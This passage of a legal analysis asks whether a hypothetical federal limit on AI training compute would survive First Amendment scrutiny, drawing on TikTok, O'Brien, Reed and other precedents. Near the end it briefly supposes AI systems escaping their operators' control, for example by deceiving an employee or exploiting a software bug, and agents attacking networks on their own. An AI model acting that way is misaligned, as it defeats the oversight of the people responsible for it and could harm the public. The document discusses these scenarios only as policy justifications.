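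This reasoning could hurt the government in a case about AI training. American developers have offices, executives and bank accounts within reach of American courts, so the threat of punishment could make a licensing system work much better than it would have against China. But the difficulty of inspecting complex software could apply to AI models too.

The three judges of the D.C. Circuit had also disagreed about the level of review. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found the question difficult because the government relied partly on the fear of manipulation. He assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the Act anyway. He found both of the government's reasons compelling and concluded that no milder measure would work as well, or nearly as well. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, and Ginsburg called his conclusion "fact-bound." He gave great weight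 to the years that Congress and two presidents had spent on the problem. A new compute limit would not necessarily have a similar history.

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan thought intermediate scrutiny was enough. He relied partly on a long tradition of keeping foreign powers out of American communications. In 1912, when radio was new, Congress allowed only American citizens and companies to hold radio licenses, and it later added limits on foreign directors and shareholders. More recently, federal regulators revoked the authorization of China Telecom's American subsidiary to operate communications lines. The government would struggle to find a comparable tradition of limiting how much computation Americans may use.

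Srinivasan also argued that the fear of manipulation had little to do with any particular message. Congress would object even if China promoted truthful videos about a divisive American issue, or anti-Chinese videos that suited its purposes. The government could make the same argument if it feared that powerful AI systems would manipulate people, whatever opinions those systems promoted. However, Srinivasan was writing about a foreign government, and his opinion emphasized that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American AI companies do have these rights, though it is unclear whether training a model exercises them.

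### Did the courts defer too much?

*In Upholding The TikTok Ban, SCOTUS Compromises* is a critical commentary from Techdirt, a technology blog that had filed a brief warning against upholding the law. Techdirt describes the Supreme Court's analysis as "little more than rational basis review" under another name. It questions why Congress, if data was the real concern, did not also target other Chinese-owned platforms, such as the shopping app Temu. It also warns that future governments could restrict speech by citing national security and setting a deadline too short for proper review. But Techdirt sees a benefit in the Court's choice of intermediate scrutiny, because strict scrutiny might have lost much of its force in later cases if the Court had followed Ginsburg and upheld the Act under it.

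Wang and Lee see a paradox in the finding of content neutrality. If the government was worried about Chinese influence on public debate, the Act was partly about content. Without that worry, they argue, it is less clear why TikTok's ownership was a special danger. The second half of this argument seems weaker, because the Court gave a separate reason, which was that China had legal power over a company with data on 170 million Americans.

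Wang and Lee's criticism of the evidence is more persuasive. The courts accepted that China might misuse TikTok's data and didn't require proof that it had. Wang and Lee contrast this with a 2020 case in which a federal judge blocked one of President Trump's orders against TikTok and noted that the government had described the threat in hypothetical terms. The comparison isn't exact, since that case was decided on the limits of the President's powers under an older statute. Still, they are right that a strong vote in Congress is not itself evidence of danger. They also object that the Act threatened to close a whole platform, including its cooking lessons and pet videos, whereas speakers in the Court's earlier cases on content-neutral laws had usually kept ample alternatives.

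The D.C. Circuit had already answered much of this objection. It reasoned that judges are poorly placed to gather intelligence about foreign governments, and that on national security the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize." Judge Ginsburg added that the court was deferring to the government on the facts, not on the meaning of the First Amendment. The challengers had also conceded that TikTok collected a substantial amount of data. The evidence of content manipulation was thinner. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, and the Supreme Court did not rely on that concern.

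Even Wang and Lee accept that the courts were adjusting to a new kind of threat, which is hard to prove because outsiders cannot easily see what an algorithm is doing. Judges might reason the same way about AI models, whose inner workings are also hard to inspect. But Wang and Lee caution that the decision is not a "general license," because it rested on a rare combination of a designated foreign adversary, overwhelming support in Congress and a platform with ties to that adversary.

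The Supreme Court likewise emphasized "the inherent narrowness of our holding." It had decided the case very quickly, and it noted that new technologies call for caution. It also said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

The Court's deference to Congress had two sources, and the sample statute might not qualify for both. The rule from the cable television case covers Congress's predictions on ordinary domestic subjects, so the government could use it to defend a compute limit. The additional deference came from a case about support for foreign terrorist groups and depended on national security and foreign policy. To claim that as well, Congress would need evidence linking large training runs to dangers such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Even then, a judge could decide that a limit on American companies is too different from a law about China.

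## Would a court treat a limit on training as a rule about conduct?

The Supreme Court never decided whether the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law, but the government would have good reason to ask a court to decide that question for the sample statute. If training a model is ordinary conduct, like running a steel mill, the developers' free-speech claim could fail before the court considers the evidence on dangerous AI. If training is partly expressive, the O'Brien test probably applies. Developers could also argue that the ban singles out people who produce speech, and ask for stricter review than O'Brien provides.

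### Laws that get no free-speech review

The government's best precedent is probably *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), a U.S. Supreme Court case. An undercover deputy sheriff investigated an adult bookstore in Kenmore, New York, and reported sex acts and solicitation of prostitution there. State law required any building used for prostitution to close for a year. The store objected that this would stop it from selling books, and New York's highest court sided with the store. It applied the O'Brien test and found the closure broader than necessary, because a judge could instead have ordered the illegal activity to stop.

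The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. It held that the O'Brien test had "no relevance" to a law that punishes nonexpressive activity, not that the closure passed the test. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that every civil or criminal penalty has some conceivable effect on speech, so the store's argument would reach far too many laws. He said a law does call for review when it penalizes conduct with "a significant expressive element," such as O'Brien's burning of his draft card, or when it "has the inevitable effect of singling out those engaged in expressive activity."

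Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, concurring in *Arcara*, gave the example of police arresting a newscaster for a traffic violation. The arrest may keep the newscaster off the air, but she thought it would be absurd to analyze it under the First Amendment. Her view would change if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext to close a bookstore whose books it disliked.

*Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) extended the same thinking to newspapers. During a Minnesota election campaign, a political consultant gave reporters damaging records about a rival candidate after they promised not to name him. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from his lawsuit, even though they had published true information, because the rule that people must keep certain promises applies to everyone.

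The government would say that the sample statute is just as general. It covers any AI model above the threshold, including one that predicts the weather or designs proteins, and it applies to a chemical company as much as to OpenAI. But in the Kenmore case, the illegal sex had nothing to do with selling books, whereas a training run is how a developer makes the product that generates text. The store could also have sold the same books at another address, while the sample statute would stop a developer from training its model anywhere in the country.

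*Arcara* is also hard to reconcile with *Albertini*, which the Court decided a year earlier. Reentering a military base isn't expressive in itself, so under *Arcara*, James Albertini's case should have received no First Amendment review, yet the Court applied the O'Brien test to it. Legal scholars have offered several explanations. Michael Dorf thinks the Court reviews incidental burdens on speech when they are substantial and ignores most of the others. Elena Kagan, before she became a justice, suspected that the Court reacts to signs of an improper motive. Sri Srinivasan, who later wrote separately in the TikTok case as a D.C. Circuit judge, also emphasized motive.

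Dorf's explanation would help developers, because a ban that keeps a generation of language models from existing is a much larger burden than closing one shop. Under the motive theory, more would depend on how Congress came to pass the law.

The Kenmore bookstore eventually won when New York's highest court ruled for it a second time, relying on the state constitution, which protects expression more strongly than the First Amendment does. A state's compute limit could face a similar claim in that state's courts, but a federal ban would not.

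### A tax on ink and paper

Developers would rely on *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue*, a 1983 U.S. Supreme Court case, to show that the ban singles out speakers. Minnesota exempted newspapers from its general sales tax, but in 1971 it began taxing the paper and ink used in publications at 4%. In 1974, it exempted the first $100,000 worth of paper and ink that each publication used in a year.

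After that change, only 11 publishers owed the tax in 1974. They produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, and three of them owed less than $1,000. The Star Tribune company paid $608,634 of the $893,355 the state collected, or about 68%. In 1975, 13 publishers paid, and the company's share was again about two-thirds.

The Court struck down the tax. Apart from the structure of the tax, it found no evidence that Minnesota wanted to punish or censor anyone, but it did not require such evidence. When a legislature taxes every business, the number of people affected discourages it from going too far. That protection weakens when the tax applies only to the press, and the threat of a higher tax could discourage newspapers from criticizing the government. Minnesota therefore needed an interest "of compelling importance" that it could not achieve any other way. Raising revenue did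 not qualify, because the state could have taxed businesses generally.

The $100,000 exemption was a separate defect. Minnesota defended it as fair to small publishers, but the state gave no comparable break to small businesses in other industries. The Court thought the tax looked more like "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers" than help for struggling ones. Justice Byron White would have struck down the tax for this reason alone.

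The sample statute has a similar structure. It restricts something developers need to make their product and exempts everyone below a certain size, so in practice it affects only a few companies. A ban is also much harsher than a 4% tax. Unlike the Star Tribune, which could pay the tax and keep printing, a developer cannot pay to continue a training run over the limit.

The comparison is weaker on the question of who is singled out. Minnesota taxed ink and paper only when publishers used them. The Court contrasted this with a labor law that covered newspapers along with most other employers and exempted only a few groups, such as farmworkers. The sample statute falls between the two, because it covers AI models of every kind but not other heavy computing, such as climate simulations. A developer could point out that the known models above the threshold, such as Grok 4, are mostly general-purpose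 systems that write text. That helps only if the court already accepts that making such a system is an expressive activity. A law that applied only to oil refineries would also single out a few large companies, but it would not raise a free-speech problem.

The government would also have a better explanation for its threshold than Minnesota did. Minnesota had no reason to think that a newspaper became harmful once it used more than $100,000 of paper and ink. Supporters of a compute limit believe that size itself is the source of the danger, and the Court in *Minneapolis Star* allowed different treatment if some "special characteristic" justifies it. The Court accepted a justification of that kind in *TikTok*. If the evidence linking compute to danger were weak, the ban would be harder to defend under the O'Brien test, and a judge might also see the threshold as an arbitrary way of targeting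 a few companies.

An older case shows how a size threshold can conceal hostility toward the businesses it covers. In the 1930s, Louisiana taxed the advertising income of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Only 13 of at least 124 publishers had to pay. All but one of the affected papers had opposed Senator Huey Long, who helped distribute a circular describing the measure as "a tax on lying." The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1936. Congress could face the same suspicion if it set a compute threshold to cover one unpopular company but exclude its rivals.

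### Does a training run express anything?

The other situation recognized in *Arcara* is a penalty on conduct that is itself expressive. Courts usually identify such conduct using the test from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). In May 1970, a college student in Seattle hung an American flag upside down in his apartment window, with peace symbols attached, to protest the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University. The state convicted him of improper use of the flag. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because he intended to convey a particular message and, in the circumstances, people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it.

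A training run would probably fail this test, because it consists of thousands of chips adjusting numbers inside a guarded building, with no audience. A company could announce that it was exceeding the limit in protest, but *FAIR* suggests that this would not be enough. The law schools in that case had to explain why they were keeping military recruiters away, and the Court took that need as a sign that the conduct itself was not very expressive.

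Developers would have a better chance under *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian, and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), in which the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade refused to let a gay rights group march. The Court held that the parade was protected even though it had no single clear message. It reasoned that if the First Amendment required one, it would not protect Jackson Pollock's paintings or Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky." Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how much of the *Spence* test remains.

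Following *Hurley*, a developer could describe training as composing a work rather than performing a symbolic act. It would then not have to identify a message in the 60 trillion tokens of training text or the resulting weights. But nobody examines a model's weights for what they express, as people do with a painting or a parade, so the developer would have to argue that making the model deserves protection because of what it later produces.

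### What code says and what it does

Courts faced a similar problem with computer programs, which people can read and machines can run. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. Federal rules classified encryption software as a munition, so he needed a license to publish it where foreigners might read it. A district court held that his source code, the version programmers write and read, was speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government loosened its rules. Mark and Scher point out that the decision is not binding precedent.

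In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit considered a law professor's plan to post encryption programs on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

The Second Circuit took that approach further in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued under a federal law against distributing such tools. The court accepted that the program was speech but concluded that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, regardless of any ideas it conveyed to a reader. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting the program.

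All three disputes were about publishing code. The sample statute would let a developer print its training software in a journal, teach it to students or put it online, and would forbid only running the software past a certain number of operations. The ban therefore seems even more focused on function than the DVD law, and these cases give developers little basis for demanding more than intermediate scrutiny. They also don't establish that running a program on one's own computers is speech at all.

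Mark and Scher apply the distinction to the parts of an AI system. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but not weights, which no human can read in any ordinary sense. They compare a language model to a skyscraper, which may be a work of art but still needs elevator shafts and fire exits that the government can regulate. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's structural and expressive parts are harder to separate than a building's, because the model's function is to produce language.

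Part of their argument depends on a questionable reading of *Bernstein*. They write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and they compare weights to it. But the panel left the status of object code open. Their view of weights may still be right, but precedent supports it less than they suggest. Their view also matters less for a limit on training than for a law against publishing weights.

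### Is training an editorial choice?

Developers' most ambitious argument concerns the decisions they make during training. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a TechFreedom paper on why the First Amendment protects AI, compares an AI company to a newspaper editor. Its best example is Google's image generator, which produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google because they assumed its choices had shaped the pictures, and Google soon changed those choices. In a 2024 Lawfare article, the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh similarly compared AI companies to publishers.

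Even if this is correct, the sample statute leaves such choices to the developer. Barthold also accepts that the government can regulate an AI company's energy use, cybersecurity and data practices. A limit on training operations looks more like a limit on energy use than an order to change a chatbot's opinions.

Barthold's second argument avoids this difficulty by relying on the public's right to receive information. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court reasoned that sellers would stock fewer books and the public would lose access to protected ones. Developers could argue that a limit on model size also restricts what the public can read. But unlike the Los Angeles ordinance, which gave sellers a reason to avoid books that might contain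 sexual material, the sample statute gives developers no reason to avoid any subject.

Several other scholars argue that AI output is not speech. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, reasons that developers design a language model to produce almost any text, cannot predict most of its output, and would disagree with much of it. Salib compares treating the output as the developer's speech to treating a child's words as the parents' speech. According to Lawfare, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy emphasize that no human knows what a model will produce before it does so, and David Atkinson and two colleagues argue that models have no intention to communicate.

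Salib compares AI to other things that help people speak, such as loudspeakers, television cables, and paper and ink, and concludes that regulations of these tools should receive intermediate scrutiny. His conclusion supports applying the O'Brien test to AI, especially since he favors strong safety laws and advises the Center for AI Safety. The comparison with paper and ink is a little awkward, though, because Minnesota lost its case over a tax on those materials. A law regulating a tool for speech receives intermediate scrutiny only if it does not single out the people who use the tool to speak.

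Salib also offers a more lenient alternative, the test from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused to let a Belgian Marxist enter the country to speak to American academics. The academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but the Supreme Court required only that the government have a legitimate reason for keeping him out. Salib suggests treating AI output likewise, as speech from a speaker who has no constitutional rights. A compute limit would easily pass that test. But the case was about immigration, where Congress has unusually broad power, so the test may not apply to what American companies build in the United States.

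Özden makes the strongest claim about training itself, and it does not depend on who owns a model's output. Anthropic writes a long document describing the values it wants its Claude models to have and trains the models on it. Özden sees expression in both steps. Writing the document is ordinary speech, and training requires people to judge such things as whether a model refuses too often or has started to sound preachy. In this view, the weights are the finished work, much like the custom wedding websites in *303 Creative*.

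Yet Özden thinks that compute thresholds would receive only rational-basis review because they are content-neutral, and that the O'Brien test would apply only if a company could not comply without retraining its model's values. This seems too generous to the government. Content-neutral laws that restrict expression normally receive intermediate scrutiny, as the sleeping ban in *Clark* did. If training is as expressive as Özden says, forbidding a training run restricts expression directly, whatever the government's reason. But Özden was discussing proposals that Anthropic supports, and rational-basis review is easier to defend for a threshold that triggers only safety duties than for one that carries a prison sentence.

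The sample statute could also come close to the situation Özden describes, because it counts later fine-tuning. The model in the earlier example used 9 × 10^25 operations, which leaves its developer 10^25 for later training. Suppose the developer uses up that allowance and then decides that the model is too deferential to politicians. The developer could filter the answers or write new instructions, but it could not train the model further. The ban would then block a specific editorial decision. Congress could avoid the problem by exempting fine-tuning, but that would create a loophole.

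### What courts have said about AI so far

The first notable ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." Barthold, who strongly disagrees with the decision, says Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about hateful posts to an AI system.

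The ruling gives the government only limited help. Conway was deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit at an early stage, and the dispute concerned a chatbot's messages, not its training. Barrett had only raised a question, in an opinion no other justice joined. Still, the decision shows that a federal judge may refuse to assume that a language model's output is speech, so developers would need to prove that it is with evidence about how they build their models.

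A March 2026 ruling on California's AB 2013 came closer to the subject of training. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including its sources, its size and whether it includes copyrighted material. Elon Musk's xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak and was an indirect attempt to influence its models' opinions. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his decision.

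Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products, and applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. He found nothing in the law's text to suggest that California wanted to change what xAI's models say. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning later, once there was more evidence, but had not shown that it was likely to win. The published excerpts concern what a company must say about its training data and do not discuss whether training is expressive. They do suggest that when a law only deals with how developers make a model, a judge may be unwilling to infer a hidden plan to control the opinions in its output. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May 2026.

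In July 2026, xAI brought another free-speech case, against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the court refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company appealed the same day. Because the ruling rested mainly on delay and harm, it gives little guidance on whether AI output is speech. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports that Minnesota called the law narrowly tailored, an argument that matters when a court applies heightened scrutiny, so the state was not defending it only as a rule about a product.

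### Why O'Brien is the likeliest route

If training has some expressive element, the O'Brien test fits the sample statute better than the alternatives. The ban restricts a physical process, applies whatever a model is for, and affects expression by limiting the systems people can use to produce it. The *Corley* court applied intermediate scrutiny to a program that was both speech and a working tool. Salib would apply it to AI as an aid to speech, though he denies that AI output is protected.

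Judges also have a practical reason to apply the *O'Brien* test. A trial judge who doubted that training was expressive could still apply the test and uphold the ban, so that the decision would stand even if an appeals court found that training was expressive. The Supreme Court took this approach in *FAIR*. A judge who wanted to strike down the ban could not as easily leave that question open, because a law that regulates no expression cannot fail the test.

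Small changes to the ban could lead to a different kind of review:

| Version of the law | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on electricity use at every large industrial site | No free-speech review | It is a general rule about nonexpressive conduct, as in *Arcara* |
| The sample statute | O'Brien test, if training is partly expressive | It limits operations, whatever the model is for |
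| The same limit, but only for models that produce text or images | Possibly stricter review | It singles out makers of expressive products, as in *Minneapolis Star* |
| A ban on training large models on political writing | Strict scrutiny | It depends on the subject of the training data |
| The same limit, unless an agency approves the run | Possibly the rules on prior restraints | Developers would need permission in advance |

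Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI could survive even if the First Amendment protects model development, as long as it gives developers enough procedural safeguards. Adding an approval process to a ban could therefore make it less severe but also open it to challenge as a prior restraint.

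Enforcement could also change the classification. If three companies exceeded the limit and prosecutors charged only the one whose chatbot had criticized the President, O'Connor's warning about pretext would apply. The company could claim retaliation for speech even if the ban itself was a valid rule about conduct.

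## Is a compute limit unrelated to the suppression of ideas?

The third part of the O'Brien test requires that the government's interest be unrelated to suppressing expression. If it is related, the court applies strict scrutiny instead. Judges check whether the law's text singles out particular content and whether the government's reason for the law depends on what someone communicates. The text of the sample statute should cause the government little trouble, but the reason is harder to defend because some of the dangers people expect from AI would come from what a model tells its users.

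### Does the text single out content?

The leading case on a law's text is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Good News Community Church, a small Arizona congregation, had no building, so it put out 15 to 20 temporary signs each weekend to announce where it would hold its service. The town of Gilbert limited such signs to six square feet and barred them from going up more than 12 hours before an event. Political signs could be much larger and stay up far longer. After the town cited the church twice and confiscated one of its signs, the church sued.

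Two lower courts had found that Gilbert did not object to the church's message, but the Supreme Court held that this made no difference. When the text of a law treats speech differently depending on its message, strict scrutiny applies even if the government's motives are innocent. The Court added that some of these distinctions are subtle because they define speech by "its function or purpose."

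Read strictly, *Reed* would threaten many ordinary sign rules. Austin, Texas, restricted billboards that advertise something located elsewhere, and an official has to read a billboard to know whether the rule applies. The U.S. Supreme Court still held in *City of Austin v. Reagan Nat. Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022) that the distinction was content-neutral on its face. Howe (2022) explains in *In Austin sign spat, court declines to strike down billboard regulation* that Justice Sotomayor reasoned that the city had not singled out any topic and that its rule depended only on location. According to Haynes Boone's *Sign Ordinances and the First Amendment*, the majority made an exception for rules that officials craft as a subtle way of controlling content.

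Justice Clarence Thomas, who had written the *Reed* opinion, thought the majority in *City of Austin, Texas v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* was abandoning it. In his dissent (Thomas, 2022), he imagined a sign outside a Catholic bookstore that reads "Go to Confession." To apply the city's rule, an official would have to read the sign and then find out whether a priest ever hears confessions there.

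The sample statute should pass under either approach, because an investigator could apply it without reading the training data or the model's answers. Congress could lose this advantage if it defined the covered models by their capabilities, as some current bills do, because officials might then have to judge a model's outputs.

### Does the harm depend on a message?

Under *Reed*, even a neutrally worded law is content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of speech. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) shows how this applies to a law that regulates conduct.

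During the 1984 Republican convention in Dallas, Gregory Lee Johnson burned an American flag at the end of a protest march. Nobody was hurt, but several witnesses testified that the burning had seriously offended them. Texas convicted him of desecrating a venerated object, sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him $2,000. The Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four.

Texas said it wanted to prevent breaches of the peace, but the Court set this interest aside because no disturbance had occurred or threatened to occur. Texas also wanted to preserve the flag as a symbol of national unity. The Court found that this concern arises "only when a person's treatment of the flag communicates some message." Someone who burned a dirty flag to dispose of it would not have broken the Texas law, and federal law recommended disposing of flags by burning. So the state's interest was related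 to expression, and the O'Brien test did not apply.

Congress responded with a federal law that left out the Texas law's language about offending people and punished almost anyone who burned or mutilated a flag. The Supreme Court struck that down too, in *United States v. Eichman* (1990). The new text was more neutral, but the government's reasons for it still depended on what flag burning communicates.

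A useful question in applying these cases to AI is whether a harm would still occur if no one ever read or heard the model's output.

| Feared harm | Would it occur if nobody read or heard the output? | Is the interest related to expression? |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a power company's network without human direction | Yes | Probably not |
| A foreign government steals a model's weights | Yes, although later harm depends on how it uses them | Probably not |
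| A model explains to a user how to make a biological weapon | No | Arguably |
| A model persuades millions of voters with misleading arguments | No | Almost certainly |

### When the danger is information

Suppose Congress passes the sample statute mainly because it believes that larger models could teach amateurs to make biological weapons. Developers would argue that although the ban limits computation, Congress's real concern is what the models would say. The harm could happen only if a model gave someone technical information and that person understood it. This is probably the best argument against applying the O'Brien test to the sample statute, and two Supreme Court decisions support it.

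The U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal law against giving foreign terrorist organizations "material support," including training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to resolve disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and that the O'Brien test should apply.

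The Court disagreed. The plaintiffs could legally share general knowledge with the PKK, but teaching its members a "specific skill" was a crime, so whether their speech was legal depended on what they said. A chatbot that explains a laboratory technique is also teaching a specific skill. Cole (2013), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, notes that the justices unanimously rejected intermediate scrutiny.

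However, the Court emphasized that the act "triggering coverage under the statute consists of communicating a message." A training run would trigger the sample statute even if the model never explained anything to anyone. The decision therefore shows that instruction is speech, but not that a limit on computing operations is a limit on instruction.

Developers might also win the argument about the standard and still lose the case, as the plaintiffs did. The Court upheld the law as applied to them by six votes to three. It reasoned that even training a terrorist group for peaceful purposes could free up the group's resources and make it look more legitimate, and it deferred to Congress and the State Department on those facts. But it relied partly on the law's narrow reach, since Americans could still say whatever they liked about the PKK if they acted independently of it. The sample statute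 isn't similarly limited to organizations that Congress considers dangerous.

The other decision is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacy records show which drugs each doctor prescribes, and drug companies bought this information to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, without the doctor's consent. The definition of marketing, which Thomas quotes in his Austin dissent, covered any activity "used to influence sales or the market share of a prescription drug."

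Vermont argued that the records were a product like any other. The Supreme Court struck the law down, six to three, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech and that Vermont had singled out marketing by drug manufacturers. The state had worried that this data made sales representatives too persuasive, and the Court replied that a state may not restrict speech for that reason.

That reply would be a serious problem for a compute limit that Congress justified by the risk of AI persuasion. Even if the courts decided that a model has no speech rights, people would still use it to write advertisements and campaign speeches. But Vermont's law named a type of speech and a type of speaker in its text, whereas the sample statute names neither. The case therefore gives developers a good argument against that justification but a much weaker one against the ban itself.

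### What the government could reply

The government's best reply is to rely on dangers that don't depend on communication. One is loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Another is an attack that a model carries out itself. AI agents, systems that perform tasks by operating other software, often act by writing commands that a computer executes. The commands are text, but they can shut down a hospital's network without anyone reading them. The *Corley* court drew a similar distinction between the information a program conveys to a reader and the program's ability to decrypt a DVD.

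Developers could object that a model might escape its operators' control by deceiving an employee, which requires communication. This objection doesn't seem very strong, because the government would want to prevent the escape whether the model deceived an employee or exploited a software bug, and would have no interest in the ideas the model used.

The government's burden of proof limits this reply more seriously. If Congress's best evidence concerned weapons instructions and its evidence of loss of control were mostly theoretical, emphasizing the instructions would make the danger easier to prove but tie the ban more closely to speech, while emphasizing loss of control would loosen that tie but make the danger harder to prove. *TikTok* partly eases this problem, because the Court there asked whether Congress would have passed the law for its content-neutral reason alone. But that reason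 would still have to be important enough to justify the ban.

The government could also draw on cases about nude dancing. In *Barnes v. Glen Theatre* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana ban on public nudity that required dancers in South Bend to wear at least pasties and a G-string. Five justices voted for Indiana, but for different reasons. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and two others applied the O'Brien test and held that the state was protecting order and morality. They thought Indiana objected to public nudity anywhere, not to the dancers' erotic message. Justice Antonin Scalia thought a general ban on conduct needed no First Amendment review. Justice David Souter relied on "secondary effects," crimes such as prostitution and sexual assault that tend to occur around nude dancing clubs.

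Souter's idea gained support in *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000), which upheld a similar ordinance in Pennsylvania. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, applied the O'Brien test and accepted the city's concern about secondary effects. But Souter now thought the city should have to produce evidence of those effects, and admitted he had asked too little of Indiana nine years earlier.

The secondary-effects cases would help the government with harms surrounding a training run, such as theft of the model's weights. That theft is dangerous regardless of what the model outputs, just as crime near a strip club hurts the neighbors whether or not customers understand the dance. Weapons instructions are much harder to describe as a secondary effect, because the attack would result from a reader using the information.

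The Supreme Court had already limited the secondary-effects doctrine in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), which involved a ban on signs near foreign embassies that might bring the foreign government into "public odium." As the Court summarized that case in *Johnson*, the emotional effect of speech on its audience is not a secondary effect. That would seem to rule out using the doctrine against AI persuasion. Whether the doctrine could apply to weapons instructions is less clear. In a footnote in *Johnson*, the Court suggested, without deciding, that preventing an audience from turning violent may not be related to expression in the same way as preventing it from taking offense.

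The government could argue that a terrorist who follows a model's instructions is more like a violent audience than an offended one. But the Court in *Johnson* also refused to let Texas assume that a provocative message would lead to violence. It required a careful look at the actual circumstances, including whether the speech was likely to produce "imminent lawless action." A ban on training a model applies long before anyone knows who will ask the model for help or why.

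### How much does motive matter?

In *O'Brien*, Chief Justice Warren wrote that a few Congress members' statements about protesters were not grounds for striking down the draft card law. Later cases allowed more evidence of purpose. In *Reed*, the Supreme Court said that strict scrutiny applies to a law the government adopted "because of disagreement with the message" of the speech it regulates. The *Reed* opinion cites *O'Brien* as a case where the law's text had no connection with speech but the Court still examined the government's interest.

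A court can ignore legislators' private feelings and still ask what problem the government is trying to solve. The line between the two is blurry, and the Court has not always drawn it in the same place. Vermont's legislature wrote findings into its law on prescription data, including that drug marketing often conflicted with the state's goals, and the Court treated them as evidence against the state. The preamble to Erie's ordinance said that the city wanted to limit a recent increase in nude live entertainment. Pennsylvania's highest court took this as a sign that the city wanted to suppress the dancing, but Justice O'Connor read it as a reference to secondary effects and repeated Warren's warning about motive.

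One possible explanation is that Vermont's findings matched a text that singled out marketers, while Erie's preamble came with a text that banned all public nudity. If that is right, evidence of motive matters most when it confirms what the text already suggests, and the sample statute's neutral text would then give it some protection. That protection is limited, though. The flag law in *Eichman* also had a fairly neutral text, but it failed because the government could not offer any reason for it that was unrelated to expression.

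Where Congress states its reasons would also matter. A court could dismiss one senator's angry remark much more easily than a finding in the statute itself that "models above the threshold will distort public debate." A careful drafter would write findings about cyberattacks, stolen weights and loss of control, and leave out persuasion. Developers would call these findings a pretext, but they would need more than a few hostile speeches to prove it.

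### How exemptions could change the result

Congress would probably face pressure to add exemptions. An exemption that depends on who is speaking or what they talk about can make a ban harder to defend, even if it also makes the ban less harmful.

Congress might exempt the military and intelligence agencies from the compute limit. This would favor one speaker over others, but under *Reed*, strict scrutiny applies to such laws only when the preference for a speaker reflects a preference about content. An exemption for classified research on cyberdefense probably doesn't reflect one. An exemption for every federal agency would be riskier, since the White House could then publish its views using a model that no newspaper was allowed to build. In *Sorrell*, the Court noted that Vermont could give its prescription data to academics who promoted generic drugs, even though it barred drug companies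 from using the data to promote their own. Congress could reduce the problem by limiting the exemption to national security work and forbidding agencies to use the exempt models for public communication.

The effect of an exemption for medical models would depend on what "medical" means. If it covered a chatbot that answers health questions, the developer's right to train the chatbot would depend on its subject. Under *Reed*, a rule about an entire topic is content-based even if it treats every opinion on that topic equally. *City of Austin* would not help the government much, because the rule in that case depended on a sign's location rather than its topic. An exemption for models that predict how a drug binds to a protein would be legally safer, because it describes a technical task, though developers could still argue that it defines models by their function or purpose. The exemption could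 also weaken the government's justification for the limit, since a model that is good at designing drugs might also be good at designing toxins.

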